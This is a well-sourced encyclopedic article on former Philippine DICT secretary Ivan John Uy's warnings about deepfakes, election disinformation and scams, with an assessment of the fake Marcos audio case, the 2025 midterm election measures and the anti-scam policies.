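# Ivan John Uy on deepfakes, AI-enabled disinformation and scams in the Philippines

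## Ivan John Uy, his department and his account of the danger

Ivan John Uy is a Filipino technology lawyer who headed the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) under President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. from mid-2022 until 6 March 2025. The department is responsible for internet access, online public services and cybersecurity in the Philippines. In his last thirteen months in office, Uy warned repeatedly that criminals and political operators would use deepfakes against Filipinos. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Uy expected deepfakes to cost people money and to mislead voters in the midterm elections of 12 May 2025, and he complained that his department did not have enough funding, staff or legislation to work with.

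### Uy's office and the agencies around it

Uy had run a government technology office before. Rappler traced his career from legal researcher at the Supreme Court to its chief information officer, and then in 2010 to the Commission on Information and Communications Technology. President Benigno Aquino III dissolved that commission in 2011, and the DICT was created only in 2016, as Manila Bulletin (2022) recounted when Marcos nominated Uy. The nomination was announced on 30 May 2022, according to Domingo (2022) in *Marcos picks PNoy's ex-Cabinet member Ivan Uy as next DICT chief*. The Commission on Appointments, a body of legislators that vets Cabinet members, had not approved him when Congress went into recess, so Marcos reappointed him and, according to the presidential broadcaster RTVM (2022), swore him in on 6 October 2022. The commission confirmed him on 7 December.

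On the evening of 6 March 2025, the Palace press officer, Claire Castro, told reporters that Marcos had accepted Uy's resignation that day. She gave no reason. *DICT Secretary Ivan John Uy resigns* (2025) counted him as the third Cabinet member to leave in under a month, while the president was reviewing his secretaries' performance. The DICT confirmed the resignation on 7 March. An undersecretary, Paul Mercado, ran the department until Marcos appointed Henry Aguda, a former bank chief executive. *Marcos names digital technocrat Henry Aguda new DICT chief* (2025) reported the appointment on 20 March, so any statement by a "DICT secretary" in the seven weeks before the vote is Aguda's.

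Headlines also attribute remarks from several offices to "the DICT". The Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC) is the anti-cybercrime agency attached to the department. Uy called it "our CICC", but it has its own director, Alexander Ramos, and its own appropriation. The Commission on Elections (Comelec) is a constitutional body outside the department, and it gives the orders during an election period. At a press forum on 29 January 2025, Uy said that Comelec had full jurisdiction and that the DICT acted as its deputy (*DICT deploys teams to combat election-related misinformation*, 2025).

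The Presidential Communications Office (PCO) speaks for the Palace, so it is the natural place to check whether the president really said something. Undersecretary Jeffrey Ian Dy of the DICT told GMA News how he checked one suspected fake. He did not know whether the event had happened, so he called an assistant secretary at the PCO, who denied it, and then the National Security Council, which also doubted it. The PCO then posted a denial on its official social media accounts.

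### What Uy meant by a deepfake

Uy gave his fullest definition of deepfakes on 5 August 2024, in the first episode of a Palace interview programme. According to the transcript, the Presidential Communications Office's *Malacañang Insider hosted by Ms. Daphne Oseña-Paez*, he described a tool that makes something appear real when it is not, often by laying one person's voice or image over another's. He said film and television had long used it to make an actor in a studio appear to be on a prairie, and that people used to call this special effects.

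The host then asked whether a different intention turns an effect into a deepfake. Uy agreed, and said the intention was to make something appear to be what it is not. So the test he is remembered for was partly her suggestion. His wording of it is slightly too broad, because it also covers the film effect that makes a studio look like a prairie. Presumably he meant an intention to deceive people about what really happened.

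Comelec's definition is tighter. Baron (2024), in *Comelec ramps up fight vs deepfakes*, reported that it requires the use of AI and a realistic fabrication that falsely makes an event or statement appear to have occurred. It has no test of intention. Uy did not always apply one either. Six months earlier he had spoken of "parody Deepfake sites" that carry a disclaimer, which would hardly count under his August test. This inconsistency is harmless in conversation, but in a criminal statute, including a test of intention would determine whether a prosecutor had to prove what the maker of a video intended.

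### The warnings, February 2024 to January 2025

Uy made the first of the statements on 8 February 2024, when he went to the Palace to present a national cybersecurity plan for 2024–2028. A reporter asked about experts' fears that deepfakes might appear in the next elections. According to the Presidential Communications Office's *Press Briefing of Ms. Daphne Oseña-Paez* (2024), Uy answered that this was already happening in elections around the world. He said the software could imitate a person's looks and voice and put words into their mouth. He described an arms race in which criminals adopt each new technique and defenders use the same technology to counter it.

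By 25 April, Uy could cite a Philippine case, as the PCO had warned two days earlier about a fake recording of Marcos. He expected more deepfakes, with about 80 countries voting that year. He said in Manila Bulletin's *DICT chief anticipates rise in ‘deepfake’ incidents as election nears* (2024) that it had become very hard to tell what was true and that people could not trust everything they saw online.

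In the August interview, Uy also described the possible consequences. Asked whether malicious campaigns would use deepfakes in the Philippine elections, he said he had "no doubt". He worried most about a forged quotation released a few days before the vote, which would leave its victim no time to say "I never said that". Outside elections, he warned that someone could post a video of a high official announcing a major disaster or explosion that never happened, and the public would panic.

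In Singapore on 16 October 2024 he was more hopeful about remedies, telling ABS-CBN News' *Philippines working with AI providers to root out deepfakes* (2024) that AI companies were consulting governments about the problem. Then, at the forum of 29 January 2025, he made the point about evidence in its bluntest form. People used to treat an image as indisputable proof of an event, and now it was not. He said the DICT had people searching social media for fakes to report, and Ronda (2025), in *DICT, Comelec partner vs fake news*, quoted him naming Viber groups, chat groups on a private messaging app, among the biggest spreaders. In a television interview the next day he was careful about rank again. Comelec had asked for help with detection, and the DICT would take its directions from Comelec. (Manila Bulletin's *DICT to aid Comelec in combating deepfakes, disinformation in 2025 polls* prints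 "Thursday, Jan. 31"; that Thursday was the 30th.)

These remarks make a stronger argument together than separately. When convincing fakes required a film studio, a recording of a politician was decent evidence of what the politician had said. If anyone with software can make such a fake, a recording is weak evidence, and the burden of proof shifts to the person it shows. A candidate may need days to get a denial to the people who saw the fake, and a government may have only minutes to respond to a false report of an explosion. Forgers, meanwhile, don't have to wait for a court order or a purchasing committee. On this view, even a modest number of fakes could do serious damage if they came at the right moment.

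Uy offered few figures to show the scale of the danger. He called deepfakes "quite rampant" in February and pointed to the United States in August, but gave no count either time. Some of what he described also doesn't require AI. In January he explained that the problem on Viber was articles falsely presented as coming from real news organisations. In Singapore he spoke of misinformation that gives part of a statement without its context. A clip cut that way is a cheapfake, which is misleading media made by simple editing, false captions or reuse out of context. His concern with timing and trust applies equally to these cases, but the arms race between AI forgers and AI detectors does not.

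### "We need weapons"

Uy accompanied nearly every warning with a request for resources. "If this is a war, we need weapons," he said in April 2024, meaning budget, training and tools. His most concrete complaints were about staffing. In February he had said that the government's list of approved posts still included a punch-card feeder and a telephone operator but no cybersecurity or AI expert. In August he reported that about seven people had left his cybersecurity group for private employers paying two or three times the government salary.

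The other part concerned the rules for spending. Uy wanted "special funds" because ordinary procurement was too slow against criminals who move "extremely fast", and because standard rules made it hard to shelter informers. He argued that the DICT was a security agency and should have the flexibility of one. Such money is called confidential funds in the Philippines. GMA News' *Senate converted P300M DICT confi funds for 2024 into auditable allocations* cites the official definition of them as money that civilian agencies use for surveillance in support of their mandate.

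The DICT had earlier asked for P300 million (Philippine pesos) in confidential funds for 2024 to fight scams. On 10 October 2023 the House of Representatives cut the request to zero, along with those of four other offices including the vice president's, and moved the money to agencies defending Philippine claims in the West Philippine Sea. Uy protested that the cut signalled to cybercriminals that the country was "an open city", Cabico (2023) reported in *DICT to appeal removal of confidential funds, warns of blow to cybersecurity*. Uy also pointed to the recent theft of some 734 gigabytes of data from the state health insurer. He argued for keeping the spending secret because ordinary budget lines could show criminals how well the country was defended, according to Manila Bulletin's *DICT to ask Senate to reconsider removal of confidential funds* (2023).

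Uy had sympathisers in the Senate. Senator Villanueva told GMA News that funding the DICT was a "no brainer". But in November the senators moved P280 million of the requested secret funds into ordinary line items and dropped the remaining P20 million. Senator Grace Poe, who defended the department's budget on the floor, said this would let state auditors see what the equipment was for. The largest items were advanced anti-virus systems (P79.7 million), devices for monitoring other agencies' networks (P72.3 million) and software for the national security operations centre (P48.2 million). In Manila Bulletin's *'It will be very challenging'* (2023), Uy said it would be "very challenging" but that he accepted the legislature's judgement, and he left open the possibility of requesting a supplementary budget. The final budget bill did not restore the secret funds.

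Most of the Senate's reasons for distrust predated Uy's tenure. In late 2019, under Secretary Gregorio Honasan, the DICT drew P300 million in confidential funds in three cash advances of P100 million each. Undersecretary Eliseo Rio resigned soon after. He told The Philippine Star (2020) that the department had no use for such money and no mandate for surveillance, and he warned that the money was not subject to regular audits. The department answered that it had a mandate to protect users of information technology, had spent the money legitimately and had accounted for it to the Commission on Audit, according to *DICT: P300-M confidential fund ‘legitimately used’ for cybersecurity concerns*. An opinion piece in Vera Files contends that such accounting means little, since the auditors receive only a general report of how an agency used the money and cannot publish it. In GMA News' *Grace Poe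 wants DICT to prove need for P300-M confidential funds*, Poe objected that the DICT had used only 32.2% of its budget in 2022, and she wanted auditors to explain what had become of P1.2 billion in earlier confidential funds.

Uy was still complaining a year later. "We have zero intel files, zero confidential funds," he told Solano (2024), in *DICT on cybersecurity woes*, adding that legislators were averse to the word "confidential". He was right that the 2024 budget law, in the Department of Budget and Management's text, has no confidential item for the DICT, but Congress had given him most of the P300 million in another form and later gave more. The line for technology and cybersecurity policy rose from P735.6 million in 2024 to P1,068.8 million in 2025. The CICC's budget rose from P469.8 million to P1,309.7 million, including P750 million for a new cybercrime command centre, according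 to the Department of Budget and Management's *General Appropriations Act, FY 2025* (2024).

Uy did not get speed or a way to pay informers. None of the Senate's six items covers either, or mentions deepfakes. It is also not obvious that secret funds would have stopped the resignations, which were about salaries and job classifications. Uy's colleagues sometimes sounded less short of resources. Manila Bulletin's *Gov't has enough tools to counter AI manipulation in 2025 polls* (2024) reported that in September 2024 Ramos assured the public that the government had enough technology to counter deepfakes, though in the Presidential Communications Office's *DICT searching for anti-deepfake technology* he is still looking for it.

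### The law as it stood in 2024

In the August interview, the host also brought up Republic Act 11930, a law against the online sexual abuse of children, which she said covered deepfakes and AI only when the victim was a minor. She asked what protection adults had. "For now, the only protection would probably be defamation," Uy replied, and he agreed when she added cyber libel, which is defamation online.

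Uy attributed the gap to the way courts read criminal statutes. They read them strictly, in favour of the accused, so a judge cannot stretch a law about children to cover a grown woman whose face someone has put into a video. Legislators would have to act, and Uy wanted them to pass one broad law on online harm. Dy, also in his department, had already called on the House in February to regulate misleading AI videos, according to Porcalla (2024), in *DICT: Deepfakes, AI red flags as 2025 polls near*. The security expert Art Samaniego likewise told GMA News that the country had no law against deepfakes and should pass one before the election.

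Two other obstacles would remain even under a new law. The first is that many offenders work from abroad. An international agreement lets countries pursue child sexual abuse material across borders, but Uy said that nothing comparable existed for deepfakes. The second is encryption. Investigators would need a court order under the anti-wiretapping law to follow a fake through a Viber or Telegram group, and even if they got access, a defendant could still argue that a private conversation is not a broadcast.

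## Political deepfakes: the fake Marcos audio and the 2025 midterm elections

The fake recording of Marcos that Uy cited in April 2024 played over a slideshow of Chinese vessels and Philippine coast guard ships in the South China Sea. In it, an AI imitation of the president's voice said he had told his soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". Police found the material on a YouTube channel called Dapat Balita. A version lasting two minutes and 14 seconds was on TikTok by 20 April, according to VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte’s ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with China treason FAKE* (2024).

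Much of the script came from the news. On 10 April the real Marcos had said he was "horrified" by the idea that his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, had compromised Philippine territory in a secret agreement with China. A senator had already filed a resolution arguing that such an agreement, if it existed, would be treason, and the fake voice called it treason outright. The annual Balikatan military exercises with the United States were also about to begin. Only the order to the troops would have been new to someone who followed politics.

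### The denial and the removals

At 20:31 on 23 April the PCO posted a warning on Facebook that the audio was a deepfake. "No such directive exists nor has been made," it said. Manila Bulletin carried the denial at 22:41 and GMA News about an hour later.

The DICT's public comments on the investigation came mainly from Undersecretary Dy. In ABS-CBN's *DICT, law enforcement agencies probe 'deepfake' Marcos Jr. audio*, he called the recording "definitely" a cybercrime and said investigators would ask YouTube who owned the account. He hoped that a phone number attached to the account would identify the owner through SIM registration. Uy did not suggest who was responsible in the 25 April remarks that Manila Bulletin reported.

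The same day, Justice Secretary Jesus Crispin Remulla ordered the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) to find those responsible and file cases if warranted, according to Manila Bulletin's *NBI to probe Marcos' deepfake audio; unmask, file charges vs persons liable* (2024). The police anti-cybercrime chief, Sidney Hernia, said a citizen's tip had led his officers to the channel. It had since gone offline, but a second YouTube account with the same name had reposted the videos. His unit asked for the channel's data to be preserved and for a Facebook page, also called Dapat Balita, to be shut down, according to Caliwan's *ACG boosts cyber patrols, tracks culprits behind PBBM 'deepfake'* (2024).

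On 26 April the PCO announced that the fakes were offline, but when VERA Files published its fact-check on 10 May, TikTok users had reposted the video and it was still gaining traction despite the denial. The TikTok upload that VERA Files examined had received 149,900 likes and 11,800 comments before it disappeared.

### How long the fake went unanswered

*Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025), a master's dissertation at Auckland University of Technology, is the only detailed attempt to time the government's response. Zagrusvon puts the upload between 20:00 on 19 April and 19:59 on 20 April, Philippine time. On that estimate, the PCO's Facebook post came 72.5 to 96.5 hours later.

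Zagrusvon inferred the start of that interval, though its end is firm. YouTube had removed the channel before she began work, and five web archives held no copy of the relevant pages. But vidIQ, a commercial service that tracks YouTube channels, still had daily statistics for Dapat Balita. They showed about 1.24 million views on one day, then a fall of 957,551 in the next day's count, with no estimated earnings. Zagrusvon took the fall as a sign that YouTube or the channel's owner had removed something, and concluded that the clip must have gone up the day before. These figures cover the whole channel, so they cannot show how many people watched the Marcos clip. A correction for fake views or the removal of another video could also have caused the drop.

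vidIQ listed four recent uploads, and Zagrusvon's best match for the fake audio is a video whose title says that Marcos "ordered retaliation against China". vidIQ dates it 21 April. If that is a New Zealand date, as she assumes for the rest of the vidIQ data, the video went up after her window closed, and the delay falls to between 48.5 and 72.5 hours. Her second candidate, about a presidential "go-signal", has the earlier date and fits the window. So does the TikTok copy of 20 April, though someone could have posted it late in the evening. Two to four days is a safer estimate of the delay than the dissertation's figure in hours and minutes.

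Even the shorter delay is long for a false military order. It is less clear what the government was doing in that time, because the delay is measured from when the clip appeared and nobody has established when an official first heard of it. Dy's account of phoning the PCO and the National Security Council suggests that checking a fake presidential order should not take days, so most of the delay was probably in noticing the clip. The press was no quicker, since every news report in Zagrusvon's chronology comes after the PCO's post. She also found no sign that a platform had labelled the clip as AI-generated, but the original pages were gone, and a label may have been lost with them.

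Zagrusvon could not measure how far the recording spread, and she declines to infer its effect on the public. The TikTok likes show that it reached a large audience. But they took up to two weeks to accumulate, so they don't show how many people heard the fake before the denial and how many heard it afterwards and liked it anyway.

### Who made it?

Officials contradicted one another within a week about whether a foreign actor was behind the deepfake. On 25 April, PCO assistant secretary Wheng Hidalgo raised the possibility of "foreign intruders" and called the timing, during Balikatan, alarming, according to *Foreign entities eyed in Marcos deepfake clip* (2024). The next day the PCO said a foreign actor was likely, according to TIME's *Philippines Says ‘Foreign Actor’ Behind Deepfake of Marcos Urging Combat With China* (2024). Zagrusvon records that another PCO official, Patricia Kayle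 Martin, attributed this suspicion to the DICT. The National Security Council also linked the video to Balikatan.

On 29 April the CICC, an agency attached to the DICT, rejected this account. Its deputy head, Mary Rose Magsaysay, said the culprit was "definitely" not a country and that the overlap with the exercises was a coincidence, according to ABS-CBN's *Who's behind the 'deepfake' audio of President Marcos?*. She thought the maker might want attention. In Manila Bulletin's *CICC says it is looking into an individual behind Marcos' ‘deepfake’ audio* (2024), she reasoned that a person had obviously made the audio, and "you don't run after a whole country". That doesn't rule out a foreign government, since a person can work for one, but the PCO gave no public evidence that a foreign actor was involved.

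The most specific clue came from the police, who said the managers of the Dapat Balita Facebook page were listed as being in the Philippines and Pakistan. Zagrusvon dates the page's creation to 19 April 2024, which would suggest it was built for this one fake. Hernia's statement, in both Caliwan's report and the Daily Tribune (2024), gives 19 April 2021. A three-year-old page that, in Hernia's words, "keeps posting fake articles" looks more like a business that makes money from sensational headlines than a covert operation against Marcos. That is only a guess, and a foreign government could hire such a business.

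Suspicion of China is not far-fetched in general. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that used false profiles and AI-generated images to attack Marcos in comments on activists' Facebook pages. But that finding is not evidence about the 2024 recording.

Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone. On 27 April the police spokesperson, Jean Fajardo, said investigators had identified a "possible source" but were still examining that person's involvement, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *PNP identifies possible source of deepfake PBBM audio*. Despite its title, *Social media users charged over Marcos deepfake* (2024), published in May, is about a complaint that a private association of social media broadcasters took to the police. The police told the association to show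 that it had authority to complain on the president's behalf. Investigators had an internet address by then, but its user had hidden their location with a proxy server or a virtual private network. Police said identifying the person could take months, according to Caliwan's *Socmed group files complaint vs. culprits behind PBBM 'deepfake'* (2024).

The authorities got further with a July 2024 video that seemed to show Marcos sniffing cocaine. It circulated among supporters of the Duterte family, who had by then fallen out with him, according to CSIS's *Midterm Outlooks* (2025). The NBI recommended inciting-to-sedition cases against Harry Roque, a former Palace spokesman, and the vlogger Claire Contreras, PhilSTAR L!fe reported. Roque thanked the bureau, saying the case would finally prove the video authentic. Even an official denial backed by forensic work may do little to persuade people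 who already distrust the officials.

### Uy's forecast and the election rules

By the time of his Palace interview in August 2024, Uy had seen two prominent fakes of the president, so his prediction that deepfakes would feature in the coming campaign was fairly safe. He said he expected candidates themselves to use them because some wanted "full domination", according to the Presidential Communications Office transcript.

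The riskier part of the forecast was that a forged quotation would be released too late for a denial. Danilo Arao, who leads the election watchdog Kontra Daya, also expected disinformation to peak in the last days before the election, according to BusinessWorld's *Voters’ digital literacy crucial to 2025 elections*.

If someone had posted a fake at 20:00 on Thursday 8 May 2025, and the denial had taken as long as Zagrusvon calculated for the Marcos audio, it would have come between 20:30 on Sunday, the eve of the vote, and 20:30 on election day. Marcos had a communications office and the attention of the national press. A candidate for mayor would have neither, though a local campaign might notice a fake sooner.

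Comelec prepared for this mainly through Resolution 11064 of 17 September 2024, which required candidates to declare any use of AI in campaign material. Chi (2024) reported in *Comelec releases guidelines on AI use in 2025 polls* that the commission would penalise those who failed to do so or who used AI to spread disinformation about rivals or the electoral process. The resolution also treated the use of deepfakes and fake accounts as election offences. Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, had earlier said he would push for a ban on AI in campaign materials, but the commission settled for disclosure, according to *No absolute ban of AI from poll campaign*.

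Candidates, parties and campaign teams also had to register their official accounts and websites. Daily Guardian's *Comelec to regulate social media, AI in 2025 elections* reported that a task force called KKK sa Halalan, after the Filipino words for truth, honesty and justice, would monitor compliance. In November, Comelec exempted private individuals and entities from registering, even if their pages were designed to win votes for a candidate, according to The Manila Times' *Comelec amends guidelines on use of social media* (2024).

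That exemption spares ordinary citizens from having to register, but it also means that an anonymous channel like Dapat Balita would not be on the register. Comelec could still treat a deepfake on such a channel as an offence if it could find the owner, which the police had struggled to do in 2024. The offences were also limited in time. Under election law, as Comelec (2024) notes in the resolution, those that apply to candidates take effect only when the campaign period starts, which was 11 February 2025 for the national races.

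Not every campaign complied with the disclosure rule. In April 2025 the fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph reported that an AI-generated campaign video for the party-list group Ang Probinsyano lacked proper disclosure. The rule is also more useful against careless campaigners than against forgers, who have no reason to label their work.

Uy contributed monitoring teams, which he announced in January 2025. When they found a fake, the DICT would work with Comelec to get it taken down or to warn the public. Before the Marcos audio appeared, the DICT's Dy had warned that the department might be "unable to cope" with requests to take down AI fakes during the election, according to republicasia. In October 2024 he asked users to report misleading posts directly to the platforms. Philstar Tech (2024) explained that the platforms might label such posts, but that removal was not yet possible because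 the country had no law regulating social media.

Voluntary cooperation partly filled that gap. On 28 January 2025 Comelec and TikTok signed a memorandum of understanding against election disinformation, and Garcia said he wanted TikTok's help in verifying election content, according to *DICT deploys teams to combat election-related misinformation*. TikTok also built an election page with Comelec to give voters basic facts and advice on disinformation. Uy resigned less than a month into the campaign, so others ran the department for most of the campaign.

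### What happened in the campaign

The first half of Uy's forecast came true. In *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, Gonzales and Chua (2025) examined the altered images, audio and video that Tsek.ph's members debunked between 11 February and 10 May. They counted 35 different false claims, of which 11 probably involved deepfake technology. The other 24 were cheapfakes: doctored pictures, re-edited clips and invented social media posts.

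One of the deepfakes showed the president's wife, Liza Araneta-Marcos, dancing in a campaign video for the Duterte family's Senate candidates. Its maker animated a photograph she posted from Rome, where she had attended Pope Francis's funeral, so the video must date from roughly the last two weeks of the campaign. Another made Vice President Sara Duterte appear to give a speech in Mandarin. A third placed a left-wing legislator among armed insurgents. Some of the 11 had little to do with the election and used famous faces to sell dubious products or investments.

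The cheapfakes needed no AI, but they were often as direct as the deepfakes in attributing statements to people who never made them, which is what Uy feared. Someone re-edited the television host Vice Ganda's real endorsement of one Senate candidate into endorsements of 12 others. An altered picture showed the mayor of Pasig supporting his own opponent.

Gonzales and Chua describe no example of the ruinous last-minute fake quotation that Uy predicted. But their count is a weak test of that part of his prediction because it ends on 10 May, two days before the vote, and so excludes the final hours, when such a fake would have been least likely to be answered.

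The count is also limited because it records distinct claims, so a fake that millions of people watched counts the same as one that hardly anyone saw. Fact-checkers find what is public and conspicuous, and may never see a forgery passed around a private Viber group. They would also miss a deepfake good enough to fool them, while clumsy fakes of celebrities are probably over-represented. The figures show only that, among the altered material fact-checkers caught, simple editing was about twice as common as AI. They don't show how many voters believed any of it or whether it changed any votes.

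Ramos, the CICC's director, gave a much higher figure than Tsek.ph. He said his agency received 200 to 300 reports of deepfakes a day, according to ABS-CBN's *Deepfakes creating 'havoc' ahead of May polls*. At that rate, there would have been at least 17,800 reports over the 89 days of the Tsek.ph count. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because many people can report the same video, some reports will be wrong, and the CICC deals with fraud as well as politics. The Tsek.ph count is more informative about the election because someone had checked each item.

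The European Union's election observation mission (EU EOM) concluded in its final report that disinformation had "a limited impact on shaping the election campaign". It noted that the two main fact-checking organisations had reviewed only 57 election-related posts. It also credited Comelec, which sent Meta 1,326 removal requests during the campaign. Meta approved 94% of them within 24 hours. TikTok removed 4,100 posts for breaking its rules between 7 and 12 May. The DICT played a smaller part, reporting several cases to Meta in which a coordinated narrative came from abroad or many accounts posted identical messages.

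This is the best evidence that the authorities had become faster since April 2024, but the comparison is not exact. Meta's 24 hours are counted from Comelec's request, while the two to four days in the Marcos case are counted from the upload, and for most of that time probably nobody had noticed the audio. The requests also covered harmful content in general, and the report gives no separate figure for deepfakes. The mission did not measure effects on votes either. Its social media analyst, Lukasz Widla-Domaradzki, told Chi (2025), in *Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls*, that coordinated campaigns were "very hard to find" and that the full picture was beyond the mission's scope.

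A later study was more pessimistic. PressOne.PH's *Disinformation drove 2025 midterm election narratives, study finds* (2025) summarises a report by the Sigla Research Center on manipulative narratives meant to shape opinion and undermine trust in the results. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Deepfakes are a small part of the problem of false narratives. A platform can delete a false post within a day while the same story continues in thousands of other posts, many of them from people who sincerely believe it.

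A fast correction is also of little use if few people see it. Comelec's Facebook page had more than 1.5 million followers, yet the EU observers found that only six of its 276 voter-education posts reached a larger audience. Most of the others drew about 400 reactions each.

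## Scams: text messages, SIM registration and cloned voices

Most of the fraud Uy dealt with in 2023 came in text messages about prizes, parcels and bank accounts, which anyone could write without AI. The government responded mainly by requiring every SIM to be registered under a name. Uy also urged people to be more suspicious, and police raided the groups behind the messages. Figures since then provide some evidence of which efforts worked.

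### SIM registration and the ways around it

The SIM Registration Act, Republic Act 11934, was the first law Marcos signed, in October 2022. Until then, a scammer could buy a prepaid SIM card, send messages and throw it away without giving a name. Registration would let investigators trace a number to a person. Registering with false details can bring six months to two years in prison, and using a registered SIM for fraud can bring at least six years, though a fine is possible in either case, according to the Inquirer's *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams* (2024). Rights groups and technology experts had objected that registration would put personal data at risk and would not stop fraud, according to ABS-CBN's *Public warned*.

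Scammers first exploited the registration drive. In May 2023 Uy warned that they were texting people to ask whether they had registered yet and sending them to a fake site that captured whatever they typed. Scammers also told users to register their e-wallets again to activate them, which was unnecessary, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *DICT reveals text scammers’ re-programmed approach*.

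After registration closed on 25 July 2023, the problem was SIMs registered under false or borrowed names. Many Filipinos had no proper identity card, so the DICT had agreed to accept cards from barangays, the smallest units of local government. Uy admitted in Manila Bulletin's *DICT explains why text scams continue to occur despite SIM registration* (2023) that this could make fake identities easier to use. Other people registered SIMs in their own names and sold them to syndicates. Uy said he had heard "rumors" that they sold for P100 to P500 each. In a radio interview that ABS-CBN reported, he put the price at P500 or more and said some sellers registered ten SIMs at a time. Police had recently caught six people in Pasay City with 25,000 pre-registered SIMs.

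A SIM bought this way defeats the purpose of the law, because tracing it leads to the seller. Uy warned that prosecutors would charge sellers along with the syndicates, and that a lawyer would cost the sellers more than they had earned from the SIMs.

Uy said scammers also stole names and photographs from social media and used them to buy fake ID cards or even apply for genuine government ones. Some government cards came without a photograph, and the holder attached one. The Inquirer's *DICT says identity theft used to forge IDs for SIM listing* reported that the DICT was considering a limit of three or four SIMs per person. That would hinder someone selling ten SIMs registered in their own name, but not someone using many stolen identities.

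In September 2024 Alexander Ramos, the CICC's director, said that one person caught in a raid had gathered information from social media and used AI to edit photographs for SIM registration. Licsi (2024), in *DICT mulls regulating use of AI in registering SIMs by bulk*, reported that the department was considering regulating this use of AI. This was a single case, and the forgers had managed without AI before, so at most AI made an existing trick easier.

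### Did registration reduce scams?

Uy said SIM registration had reduced text scams. In September 2023 he claimed that users who used to get six or seven scam messages a day were now getting one or two, and that syndicates were moving to WhatsApp and other apps. He cited no survey. That same month the regulator, the National Telecommunications Commission (NTC), said it had received more than 45,000 complaints about text scams despite registration (Valderama 2023, *Of spam and scams*). That total doesn't refute Uy's claim, because it comes with no earlier figure for comparison.

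Senator Grace Poe, who had sponsored the SIM registration law, deplored how badly agencies were carrying it out. In June 2024 Senator Sherwin Gatchalian accused the NTC of "sleeping on the job" after raids on several companies turned up SIM cards, some registered under false identities, and scripts for love and investment scams. The NTC replied that registration was "an important tool" but "not a silver bullet against messaging scams", and that the law did not cover apps such as Viber and Telegram.

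The best figures on scam texts come from Whoscall, an app that identifies unknown callers. It reported a 200% surge in scam texts and calls in the first eight months of 2024, well after registration had closed, according to *How to use hotline 1326 and eGOVPH against fraud and fake news* (Acebuche, 2025). GMA News' *SMS scams drop 86.6% in 2025; scammers shift to making calls* reports that Whoscall counted 6,157,517 scam texts in 2024 and 822,634 in 2025, a fall of 86.6%. ABS-CBN puts 648,239 of the 2025 texts in the first quarter, which leaves only about 174,000 for the other nine months, so the steepest drop came almost two years after the registration deadline.

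Whoscall credited the closure of scam hubs, stronger blocking by phone companies and greater public awareness. In 2024 the government had shut down the Philippine offshore gaming operators (POGOs), online gambling companies, some of whose compounds housed scam operations. Whoscall's counts depend on how many people use the app, and they can't be used to separate the effect of the closures from that of the blocking. But the timing fits either explanation much better than it fits SIM registration.

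Police complaint figures are more favorable to the SIM registration law. The police received 224 complaints about scam texts in 2023, 119 in 2024 and 122 in 2025, according to the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ). Officials credited awareness campaigns and registration for a drop in messages from random numbers. But the complaint counts are tiny for a country with 118 million registered subscribers, and the police say victims are reluctant to complain.

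### Texts from fake cell towers

Some scammers then switched from SIM cards to IMSI (International Mobile Subscriber Identity) catchers, portable devices that imitate a cell tower to phones within roughly 500 metres. They can send texts under a false sender name, such as a bank's, and the phone will file those texts in the same thread as the bank's genuine messages. There is no SIM to register, and the phone company's filters cannot block the texts because they never cross its network.

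Jocel de Guzman of the consumer group Scam Watch Pilipinas told PCIJ that the devices became more attractive after 2022, when the NTC ordered phone companies to block texts with clickable links. His group first noticed the hijacked threads in 2024. One victim, whom PCIJ calls Marie, got a message in her bank's own thread saying her reward points were about to expire. She followed the link, chose a mobile phone and entered her card details to pay P55 for shipping. The scammers charged her more than P19,000. She had also typed the one-time password, so her bank treated the payment as valid and made her pay.

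None of this needs AI. Breaking up the groups has had mixed results here too. Since 2025, police have carried out 19 operations, arrested at least 22 people and seized at least five IMSI catchers and 53 text blasters, which are devices for sending texts in bulk. Some of the sellers were former POGO workers who knew which equipment to take when their employers closed. The police chief, Jose Melencio Nartatez Jr., described a "guerrilla-style distribution" of devices to smaller criminals. Police have arrested people who sell and operate the equipment, but those who build the fake websites are often abroad.

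### Uy's advice, and the call from a child

The remaining defense is the public's own caution. In January 2025 Uy said that any text with a link is a scam, because the NTC and the DICT had banned links in mass texts. In Manila Bulletin's *DICT intensifies fight vs cyber scams, strengthens cybersecurity measures* he divided the lures into a "carrot", such as a job or reward points, and a "stick", such as a threatening notice from the tax bureau. He also called some Filipinos very stubborn for ignoring repeated warnings. His rule about links is a good one and would have saved Marie, even though the message seemed to come from her bank. His 2023 advice not to answer unknown numbers would not have helped her.

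Customers' caution can only prevent fraud that relies on deceiving them. According to *Social engineering drives 39% of PH banking fraud* (Quiambao, 2026), the Bank of the Philippine Islands attributes 39% of fraudulent transactions in Philippine banking, and 36% of the losses, to such deception.

In his August 2024 Palace interview, Uy described AI fraud in which social media advertisements use a celebrity's face and imitated voice to promote a product the celebrity has never endorsed. The Presidential Communications Office's *Cybercrime, deep fakes are worldwide scourge that must be addressed* used the word "scamdemic" in paraphrasing him, but the word was the host's. The DICT passed the celebrities' complaints to the platforms, and Uy said some removed the advertisements immediately. He also wanted penalties for platforms that carry them. Scammers also use politicians' faces. In October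 2025 a doctor lost P93 million in an investment scam that used a manipulated video of Marcos, according to PwC's *Defending Filipinos against phishing, deepfakes, and digital threats in 2025*.

His other example was a new form of *budol-budol*, the Filipino term for a confidence trick. He said the caller used to be a stranger, but now parents hear their child's voice or receive a text that uses the child's pet name for them. The message calls the parent Mommy dearest and says the child is at school, has had their phone stolen and is borrowing a friend's. It then asks for fare money to be sent to an e-wallet at a given number.

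The claim that the child's phone was stolen explains why the call comes from a strange number and makes calling the child's own number seem pointless. Uy advised calling it anyway, immediately. If the child answers and asks what's wrong, the story is false. This works however good the imitation is, because the parent no longer has to judge the voice. It fails if the child is in class or the phone's battery is dead, since an unanswered call doesn't show whether the story is true. The parent then has to try the school or a friend.

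A family password would help in that case because the parent can ask for it during the suspicious call, though this depends on a frightened child remembering it. The host suggested the password and said the family should never write it down, and Uy endorsed the idea.

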